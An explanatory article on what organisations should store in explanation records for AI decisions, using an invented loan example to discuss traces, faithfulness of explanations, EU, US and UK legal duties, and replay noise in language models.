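# Explanation records for AI decisions: what to store and how much it reveals

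## What an explanation record is and which questions it must answer

An explanation record is everything an organisation stores about one decision by an AI system so that someone can later explain the outcome. The reader may be an applicant who objects the following week, or an investigator who has only the record to work from two years later. EU law calls the organisation that uses the system the deployer, and whoever develops it and places it on the market the provider.

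An AI decision relies on a model, a procedure that turns inputs into an output, usually with numbers that its developers fitted to past data. Each input, such as income, is called a feature. A language model continues text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). The text it receives, including any instructions, is called the prompt. An agent is a language model with tools that let it search, run code or send messages. It uses the results to choose its next step.

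### An invented loan decision

Take a lender that scores applicants with this formula:

Score = 30 + 20H + 20P + 20HP + 10L

H is 1 if the applicant's income is at least 40,000, P is 1 if the applicant missed no payment in the last year, and L is 1 if the account is at least three years old. Otherwise each is 0. The term 20HP adds another 20 points only when H and P are both 1. Approval requires at least 60 points.

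The applicant earns less than 40,000, missed a payment and has an old enough account, so H = 0, P = 0 and L = 1. The score is 40 and the lender declines. In a second stage a language model reads the applicant's letter, which mentions irregular income and an illness, and it too recommends decline. Lender, formula and applicant are invented. The formula is small enough to write out every possible case, a luxury that real systems rarely offer:

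| H | P | L | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | decline |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | decline (the applicant) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | decline |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 60 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | decline |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | approve |

### The trace and the explanations

The trace is the part of the record that lists inputs, versions, steps and outputs without interpreting them. For the loan, it holds the three feature values, the version of the formula, the score of 40, the letter, the prompt and the recommendation. It should also show where each value came from, because H = 0 may mean that a payslip showed 31,000 or that no payslip arrived and the software filled in a zero. An applicant would contest those two decisions differently. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents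 a system that matches patients to clinical trials and keeps a separate list of such assumptions, which are values the decision relies on although neither the case file nor the policy establishes them.

In practice, even the trace tends to be split across separate logs. Machine-learning tools log the model's run and policy engines log the rule and its result, but according to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), no single logging format covers the whole decision. The paper proposes one record per decision, containing the inputs, logic, confidence, authorisation and time.

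A complete trace of an agent's actions can still omit the reasons for them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two runs of an agent investigating a database fault, with identical tool calls and saved state. In one run, the agent checks the listener, the process that accepts connections, because it is working through the system layer by layer. In the other, it does so because it noticed "TNS" in the error message.

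In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a log can show that one agent sent another a message, but not that the outcome would have differed without it. They therefore want each link in a record to state whether the software logged it as it happened, a person or a model inferred it afterwards, or the agent merely declared it. A language model's account of its own reasons is a declaration, which they rank as the weakest evidence. The trace should record that the model wrote "irregular income", but somebody has to check the claim that this was why it recommended decline.

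### Four kinds of explanatory material

Operators add four kinds of material to the trace. A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it moved the output away from a baseline, which is a reference case or population. If the baseline is someone who meets all three conditions and scores 100, the applicant's difference from it is −60. An even split of the shared effect assigns −30 to income, −30 to the missed payment and 0 to the account, which is the same for both people. A different baseline would give different numbers.

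A *confidence score* is a number attached to an output that should express how likely the output is to be right. The recommendation to decline might come with a score of 0.9. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the cases scored 0.9 are right. The 40 in the example is not a confidence score, because it rates the applicant rather than the chance that the lender has made a mistake. Even a well-calibrated confidence score does not explain the output.

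A *rationale* is a language model's written reasons for a decision, such as "The applicant's income is irregular and may not cover the repayments." One kind is the chain of thought, the text the model writes while working towards its answer.

A *counterfactual explanation* states which changes to the input would have produced a different decision. With an income of at least 40,000, the applicant would have scored 60, and the formula would have approved. Anyone with the formula can verify this by arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't show how the language model would have judged the letter. To find that out, someone has to do a *counterfactual run*, which means rerunning the model with one thing changed and storing the result. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the result means little without the *replay noise*, which is how often the output changes when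 the input stays the same.

### Which inputs, which computation, and was it right?

"Why did the lender decline?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Most people who ask for an explanation want to know which inputs made the difference. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, built their definition of an explanation on this in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). An explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. To illustrate the third, they say a bank may properly treat income as decisive but should not rely on it to different degrees in apparently similar cases. The invented lender comes close to doing that. Because of the term 20HP, an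 income above the threshold adds 20 points for someone who missed a payment and 40 for someone who did not. An applicant who saw only one score would not be able to tell.

The eight decisions in the table follow a rule that is simpler than the formula. The lender approves anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions. A clerk could reach the same decisions by counting conditions, without using weights or a score. The counting rule correctly describes how the decisions depend on the inputs, but not how the software arrived at 40.

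For language models, researchers often settle for a behavioural account. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, and excludes the model's internal computation. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names had caused the error, but the experiment does not show how they did so inside the model. A second model predicted the effects of such edits no better with three tools for reading activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer) than it did from the transcript alone.

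Evidence about what caused a decision can't settle whether it was justified, because that also depends on rules and values. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) separates finding the main factors behind a decision from showing that the decision was right and just. If the illness mentioned in the letter changed the language model's recommendation, a correct explanation will be the applicant's best evidence against the lender. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) concludes that people may need explanations most when decisions are unjustified. Legal duties to explain vary by country and type of decision, and they differ in how much weight they give each of the three questions.

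How much must a record contain to serve readers with such different purposes? Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, calls a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things: explain the decision, tell how far others may rely on it, re-derive it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. Brandes gets from these uses to ten questions by removing one answer at a time and asking what the reader can no longer do. In terms of the loan they are:

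1. What did someone claim about the applicant, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. On what material did the lender decide?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Under which rule, and how did the decider apply it?
6. What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the result not establish? (A decline is no finding that the applicant is dishonest.)
8. What must stay true for the result to stand?
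9. Can someone re-derive the decision, and which parts resist it?
10. Where and on what grounds can the applicant challenge it?

Brandes deliberately leaves out the question of whether the lender decided correctly, because a record can be sufficient even when the decision was wrong, and such a record lets a reviewer find the error. The questions are meant for decisions that took judgement. An ordinary event log is enough where a fixed rule settles everything, which would cover the lender's formula but hardly the reading of the letter. The arguments for the proposal are stronger than its evidence, which consists of three synthetic records and 25 published statements from online platforms. Brandes also constructed a false record that passed every automatic check. This result does not depend on the sample, because any procedure that reads only the record will treat a true record and a false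 one of the same form alike. An auditor therefore needs information from outside the record to find out whether it is true.

### Faithful and plausible

The same problem affects each explanation in the record. An explanation is faithful if it names what determined the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating the two. "Irregular income" is a plausible reason to refuse a loan, and most credit officers would accept it. But if someone deletes only the sentence about the illness, reruns the language model many times, and finds that it now recommends approval nearly every time, then the stated reason left out the illness, which had tipped the recommendation toward refusal.

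A plausible but unfaithful explanation may do more harm than no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't solve this problem, because anyone who could see at a glance whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence that explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning.

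They also wanted researchers to stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and range of inputs. An explanation simplifies, so it will always depart from the model on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn".

### Prediction as the working test

One test of an explanation doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of it. The tester shows a reader a decision and its explanation, asks the reader to predict what the system will do with a changed input, and then runs the system to check. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps a reader make that prediction. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example, in which a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect the model to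 say that penguins can fly. If it says they cannot, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave the test its present form. An older version asked people to predict the output for the very input that the explanation was about, and many explanations simply give that answer away. Hase and Bansal asked about edited inputs instead, and measured how well people predicted before they saw any explanation. Only the improvement counts in the explanation's favour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, scale it by the room there was to improve:

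Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the loan table, a reader who is told "declined because income is below 40,000" may conclude that income alone decides. That reader predicts five of the other seven cases correctly, but wrongly expects a decline for the low earner with clean payments and an old account, and an approval for the high earner with a missed payment and a new account. A reader with no explanation who always predicts a decline gets three of the seven right. The gain from the explanation is therefore (5/7 − 3/7) / (1 − 3/7), or 0.5. With the explanation "approval takes two of the three conditions, and this applicant meets one", the reader predicts all seven correctly and the gain is 1.

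Mayne and colleagues call a gain of 1 perfectly faithful, which seems too generous because the counting rule achieves it without describing any of the computation. The test measures faithfulness to behaviour, which is what matters to most readers of a loan record. Conversely, Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful description of it, but no human could predict anything from them.

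Because the test requires only predictions, it can compare different kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied it to attributions and rationales from three question-answering models, with another language model as the reader. Quoting the most influential sentence of the source text raised exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. A more fluent rewrite of the attribution evidence raised them by about 2, so fluency evidently can't replace the right information. In Hase and Bansal's tests with 32 students, ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped.

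Two things can distort the result. First, an explanation may help because it contains facts about the task rather than the model. Hong and Roth found that the chain of thought of one model, Llama-3-8B, improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18, so a good part of the benefit was not specific to Llama. Second, the choice of edited inputs matters. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model explains, by comparing weights, that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. Whether it will also say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill depends mainly on the weight it assigns to a dollar bill, so a reader who guesses its answer wrong learns nothing about the explanation.

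When the output is free text, such as a summary or a letter of refusal, nobody can predict the exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) requires only that the explanation let the reader narrow the possible outputs, for example from any summary of a news report on the 2024 Olympics to summaries that mention the opening ceremony.

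## What the law requires a decision-maker to be able to explain

Organisations' duties to explain AI decisions come mainly from data protection law, the EU's AI Act and consumer credit law. No single law requires them to explain every AI decision. The duties differ in who must give the explanation, who may ask for it and how much it must contain.

### EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. In the invented loan example, the controller is the lender. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract,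 a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In cases of contract or consent, the person has the right to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

People can rarely contest a decision they don't understand, so Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets them ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own result. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

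A mobile phone operator refused the claimant, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency invoked trade secrets and told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit. The Vienna court enforcing the order saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the profile behind the refusal had shown her as not creditworthy.

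The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the agency should also supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

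The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is acceptable. It must show the person which of their data the system used. A controller can't refuse to give an explanation because the system is too complicated.

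The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That makes a counterfactual explanation a legally respectable answer, although the wording is permissive and the Court did not say that it would always be enough. The lender could write to the applicant:

> We used your income, your payment record over the last year and the age of your account. You scored 40 points and needed 60. You would have scored 60 if your income had been at least 40,000 or if you had missed no payments.

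This covers the formula in three sentences, without algebra. It would help the applicant more than the formula itself, where the effect of the term 20HP is easy to miss.

The words "actually applied" matter most for a controller's records. The Court dealt with CK's two conflicting profiles separately. If the agency had withheld the profile it sent to the phone operator, she could obtain it under her general right of access to her data. The agency also had to explain how it had arrived at that profile and why the result differed from the score it had given her. A clear explanation of some other calculation would not be enough, so in the terms used for AI explanations, the Court required a faithful explanation and not just a plausible one.

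CK could hardly check this from a short letter. Under the Court's ruling on trade secrets, a controller that considers part of the information secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a business secret. A lender therefore needs a short account for the applicant and a trace complete enough for a judge to confirm that the account is true.

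The judgment is harder to apply to the loan's second stage, in which a language model reads the applicant's letter. The lender can name the inputs and produce the prompt. It can also pass on the model's stated reason, "irregular income", but that is only the model's own account of its reasoning. If the illness had changed the recommendation, the lender would have repeated the agency's mistake without knowing it. The case concerned a conventional credit score, and the Court did not say how a controller should establish which principles a language model applied.

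Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. Having an employee approve every recommendation without reading it would probably not exempt a lender from these duties, so the record should show what the human reviewer saw and did.

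National authorities are now working out the details. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines in April 2026 and took comments until 26 May. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), they cover the content, timing and presentation of explanations. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that loan assessments are among the uses that prompted them. In the announcement of its May workshop, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority says that language models are spreading through workplace software and that the opacity of some of these systems poses "serious risks to transparency". The authority planned to issue the final guidance later in the year. Until then, the draft shows one regulator's thinking but is not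 binding.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI systems. It places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including assessing whether someone is creditworthy. The lender's language model would be covered, but the points formula might not be if people wrote all of its rules by hand. The Act's preamble excludes such software from the definition of an AI system, a distinction the GDPR does not make.

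Four articles decide what will be on file:

- Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months.
- Article 26(6) requires the deployer to do the same.

Providers and deployers have to keep only those logs that are under their control.

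These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reasons given in the preamble are that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were not ready in time.

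A fifth article, Article 86, gives the applicant herself a right to an explanation. When a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the person subject to that decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations", and the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

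Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are only partly automated. It would therefore apply to a lender whose staff consider the model's recommendation and then decide for themselves. Because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, it will mainly be used in cases like this.

In the preprint *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) points out that the article requires the deployer to say where the system's output entered the procedure and what the decision was based on, but not how the system produced the output. The provider, who knows the system's internals best, has no obligation to the applicant under this article.

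### Is Article 86 already in force?

Mahale also argues that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the legislature postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. If so, people would have a right to an explanation for sixteen months before anyone had a duty under the Act to keep the logs that could support one.

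However, Article 86 covers only *high-risk* systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk is Article 6(2). The amendment postponed that rule too, because it is in Section 1 of Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) likewise lists the classification rules among the deferred provisions. Article 6 also contains the exemptions for systems that appear in Annex III but pose no significant risk. Until Article 6 applies, a lender can't be certain whether the right covers its system.

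Mahale could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which exists whether or not Article 6 applies yet. The legislature also could have postponed Article 86 by name but did not. This reading is possible based on the wording of the starting dates alone.

The amended Article 111(2) is a greater obstacle to relying on Article 86. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the Chapter III rules start to apply, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every credit-scoring system in use in October 2026 predates the December 2027 start date, so a lender can answer that the Act does not yet apply to its system, even if Article 86 is formally in force.

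Mahale's reading therefore looks weak for the loan applicant, though a court could still disagree. Under the same provision, some people may not have the right from December 2027, although it is commonly assumed that everyone will. A lender that keeps using an older system without changing its design could stay outside Article 86 for years. Replacing the language model with a newer one might well count as a significant change, but the regulation doesn't settle that. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. None of this affects the GDPR right, which the applicant can use today.

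### What the logs must contain, and for how long

Once the logging duty begins, Article 12 will require logs that support three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, monitoring the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. Mahale observes that a provider could serve all three and still be unable to say which document search, tool call or model step settled a contested decision. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, such as those used for credit scoring, an authority will be able to demand the logs, but the provider will have chosen how much detail they contain.

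The technical documentation has to describe how the software components are designed to build on each other, but it won't show what they did in a particular applicant's case.

A technical standard could supply the missing detail. Providers that follow a standard published in the EU's Official Journal will be presumed to comply with the Act, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), so most would have good reason to adopt it. However, the European Commission has asked only that the logging standard cover "all elements referred to in Article 12". Mahale calls this circular, because the article leaves the details open and the request refers the standards bodies back to the article. Consultation on the draft standard, prEN 18229-1, closed on 20 August 2026, as Mahale reports. The draft may still specify what an agent's log would need to contain, but outsiders can't read it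 at this stage.

The law requires documentation of a system's design to be kept longer than logs of its decisions. Mahale notes that the documentation must last twenty times as long, though the two periods do not start together. The ten years for documentation run from the moment the system goes on the market. If that happens in January 2028 and the lender declines an applicant that March, the lender could delete the logs by the autumn, but the provider would have to keep the documentation until January 2038. An investigator who arrived in 2030 could learn how the system was supposed to work, but might find no record of the decision.

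Six months is a minimum, and other laws can extend it. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law, often for longer than six months. But the GDPR bars controllers from keeping personal data longer than the purpose they hold it for requires. A lender that wants to keep the full trace for several years should therefore record its reason, such as the time an applicant has to complain or sue.

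### The United States and the United Kingdom

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, have required American lenders to explain credit refusals. A lender that turns down a consumer must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

Regulation B states that citing internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. "You scored 40 and needed 60" would fail on its own, while "income below 40,000" or "missed payment in the last year" would be specific enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. With a points-based formula, the lender can read the reasons off the table of points. With a larger model, the lender has to derive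 them, usually from feature attributions, and the choice of baseline can change which reasons rank highest.

The language model's recommendation raises the same difficulty as in the EU. If the lender can't tell whether the irregular income or the illness influenced the model, it can't know that its stated reason is accurate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, wrote in a 2022 circular that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In a 2023 circular, it warned them against ticking the nearest item on a sample form when the real reason was something else. The bureau withdrew dozens of older guidance documents in 2025, and a lender would be unwise to rely on circulars for compliance. They only interpret the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B and applies even if the bureau withdraws its guidance.

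Regulation B's retention rule is also more useful for individual decisions than the AI Act's. For consumer credit, the lender must keep the application, the recorded information it used to evaluate it, and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant. That is more than four times the AI Act's minimum for logs, and the rule covers records about the applicant rather than the description of the system.

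California is adding a broader duty from 1 January 2027. Businesses covered by the state's privacy law must then tell consumers who ask how an automated system reached a significant decision about them, such as one on housing or employment. They must explain the system's logic and how they used its output. The rules apply where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Lending decisions count as significant, but the privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so many loan applicants will still have to rely on Regulation B.

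The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened its rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2026). An organisation may now automate more decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health information, but it must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The illness in the applicant's letter would be health information, so the lender would have to check those tighter limits before letting the language model decide alone.

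The ICO (2026) consulted from 31 March to 29 May 2026 on draft guidance about the new rules. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but do not have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided the case after the UK had left the EU. They may therefore not require a lender to explain the procedure "actually applied", but a lender would still find it hard to defend a decision against a challenge if its records showed only a different calculation from the one it used.

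The following table matches each duty with the material that could meet it.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Since | Artefact that could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller to the person, on request | May 2018 | Short account of the data and procedure used, possibly with a counterfactual explanation; full trace for an authority or court |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Controller to the person | May 2018 | Trace of the decision and a record of what the human reviewer saw and did |
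| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person, on request | Disputed: August 2026 or December 2027; older systems may be exempt | Statement of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Provider, with access for authorities | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Logs under its control, kept for at least six months |
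| AI Act, Article 18 | Provider, with access for authorities | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Technical documentation, kept for ten years |
| US Regulation B | Lender to the applicant | 1970s | Specific principal reasons, with the application and the information used, kept for 25 months |
| California privacy rules | Business to the consumer, on request | 1 January 2027 | Account of the system's logic and of how the business used the output |
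| UK rules on automated decisions | Controller to the person | 5 February 2026 in their present form | Notice of the decision, trace and record of human review |

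## Recording enough to run the decision again

Suppose the lender's file on the applicant holds only three numbers: income −30, missed payment −30, account age 0. These are the feature attributions worked out earlier, and they are correct, but nobody could confirm that from the file because checking them requires the feature values, the formula and the baseline. Any explanation that a reader can't recompute has this problem. The first thing to store is therefore a trace complete enough for a stranger to run the decision again.

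### What to store for a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as approve and decline. For the lender's formula, the list is short:

- **The feature values as the model received them.** The customer database is no substitute, because it changes. After a pay rise it would show H = 1.
- **The version of the model and of the code that prepares its inputs.** If the developers fitted the model to data, the lender should keep the file of fitted numbers too.
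- **The threshold in force that day.** If the lender later lowered it from 60 to 40, a rerun would approve the applicant.
- **Any rules applied after the score, with their results.** The lender might, for example, decline everyone with an open fraud alert.

The rules are easy to lose, because a separate system often applies them. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, proposes a "decision artifact" that stores the versions of the rules, the circumstances at the time, the options considered and the reason for each rejection. In a test on published rules for cloud software, Chernov could re-derive every decision from its artefact alone. An auditor could also answer six questions from the artefact and only two from an ordinary log, though Chernov chose the questions. Re-derivation worked because the decisions followed fixed rules. The lender's formula is also fixed, so a clerk could recompute the score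 of 40 in twenty years' time.

### What to store for a language model

The model that reads the applicant's letter needs a longer list.

| Item | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, with the lender's instructions and the letter, character for character | Even a corrected spelling makes a different input |
| Text of any documents the system retrieved | The lending policy may have changed since |
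| Tool calls and their results | A new credit check returns today's data |
| Sampling settings as sent | They control how much chance enters the answer |
| Exact model version | A provider may point a general model name at a newer model |
| Serving software, its version, numerical precision and hardware | The same model can answer differently on another system |
| Raw reply, extracted recommendation, errors and retries | Software can misread a reply or hide a failed attempt |

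The main sampling setting is the temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, and higher values give less probable tokens a greater chance. A seed is the starting number for the random choices.

The settings in a log can differ from the settings the program sent. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs of language models on invented financial tasks. The logs for Anthropic's models showed a temperature of zero, but the program had never sent a temperature, so the models had used the provider's default. When the program found no valid decision in a reply, it filled in the last option on its list, and the logs didn't mark these cases. A lender whose program had the same fault could record "decline" for a reply that contained no recommendation.

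Serving software, the program that runs a model and returns its answers, is the item most likely to be missing from the record. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on six such programs at temperature zero, with the same hardware and settings. Changing only the program moved one model's score on a set of maths problems by 16.6 percentage points. Two programs gave different answers to more than 360 of the 1,319 problems. An investigator who ran the same model on different software could easily get a different recommendation.

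The files also need to be arranged by stage and linked. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 records of agents developing trading strategies, with a language model as the auditor. With the files arranged and linked, the auditor found all the evidence requested, and all 44 decisions could be rerun. Without that arrangement, the auditor found 43.2% of the evidence in the same files, and no decision could be rerun. However, the reruns reused a language model's saved proposal and repeated only the checks that followed it, which is easier than getting the model to repeat its answer.

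### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025), reports a test in which the model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

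The cause begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software splits the model's long sums differently for different batch sizes, so it adds the numbers in a different order and rounds the results slightly differently. These small differences can decide between two almost equally probable tokens, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. The applicant's recommendation can therefore depend on how many other people were using the model at that moment.

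Horace He and colleagues showed that the calculation gives identical results whenever the batch is identical. Differences between runs therefore aren't caused by processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and type of processors can also change a model's output. The effect was especially strong in models that write a long chain of thought, because an early rounding difference can change the reasoning that follows. Asking the lender's model to reason before it recommends could therefore make its recommendation less repeatable.

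Different wording is harmless if the decision stays the same, but sometimes the decision changes too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly asked language models to judge other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one question, the rate was still 50% at temperature 0.

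Even decision models, which write no text and instead return one option from a fixed set with a probability for each, can give different answers when the same question is repeated. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) put 1,273 exam questions to 13 decision models three times. Depending on the model, all three answers agreed on between 92.3% and 100% of questions. In a smaller test for *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five models repeated every choice on 50 items, and the fifth repeated 96% of its choices. The probabilities also shifted slightly, which could change the outcome for a lender that automatically approves applications above a cut-off.

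### What serving software offers now

Thinking Machines Lab fixes this by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The fix makes the model slower. On a smaller model, a test job went from 26 seconds to 42 with the lab's better version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version.

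Two widely used open-source serving programs now offer the remedy as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that is still in beta and lists the processors it supports and the models its developers have tested. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a mode that is off by default and also works above temperature zero if the operator reuses the seed. SGLang includes a self-test that repeats a prompt in batches of different sizes and should get the same answer every time.

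Operators should run such a test rather than rely on the setting. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025), a student project, found that every small model it tested still gave varying answers under vLLM's first version of the feature. The project didn't test the model that the feature's developers had used, and the software has changed since.

Only organisations that run the model themselves can use the setting. A lender that uses a hosted model depends on how the provider runs it, which the lender may not be able to find out.

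### Measuring replay noise

A lender that can't remove the variation can still measure it, in four steps:

1. **Hold everything in the trace constant**, including retrieved documents and tool results. If the model makes a new credit check, the rerun also picks up changes in the applicant's data.
2. **Decide what counts as the same answer.** For the loan, this is the recommendation.
3. **Fix the number of runs in advance and keep every attempt**, including errors.
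4. **Report the count with its margin of uncertainty.**

Comparing the wording would be a poor choice in the second step. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) accepts a rerun of a prose answer if its character-match score is at least 0.10. But texts from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average, so the check could pass an answer from the wrong model. The paper mistakenly describes 0.114 as "well below" the threshold.

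The lender sends the unchanged prompt 30 times at temperature zero. The model recommends declining in 27 runs and approving in 3. With so few runs, the true decline rate is uncertain. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is 74% to 97%.

Fewer runs could have missed the variation. Khatchadourian calculates that if a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs 43%. An auditor who tried the letter three times would probably conclude that the recommendation was stable.

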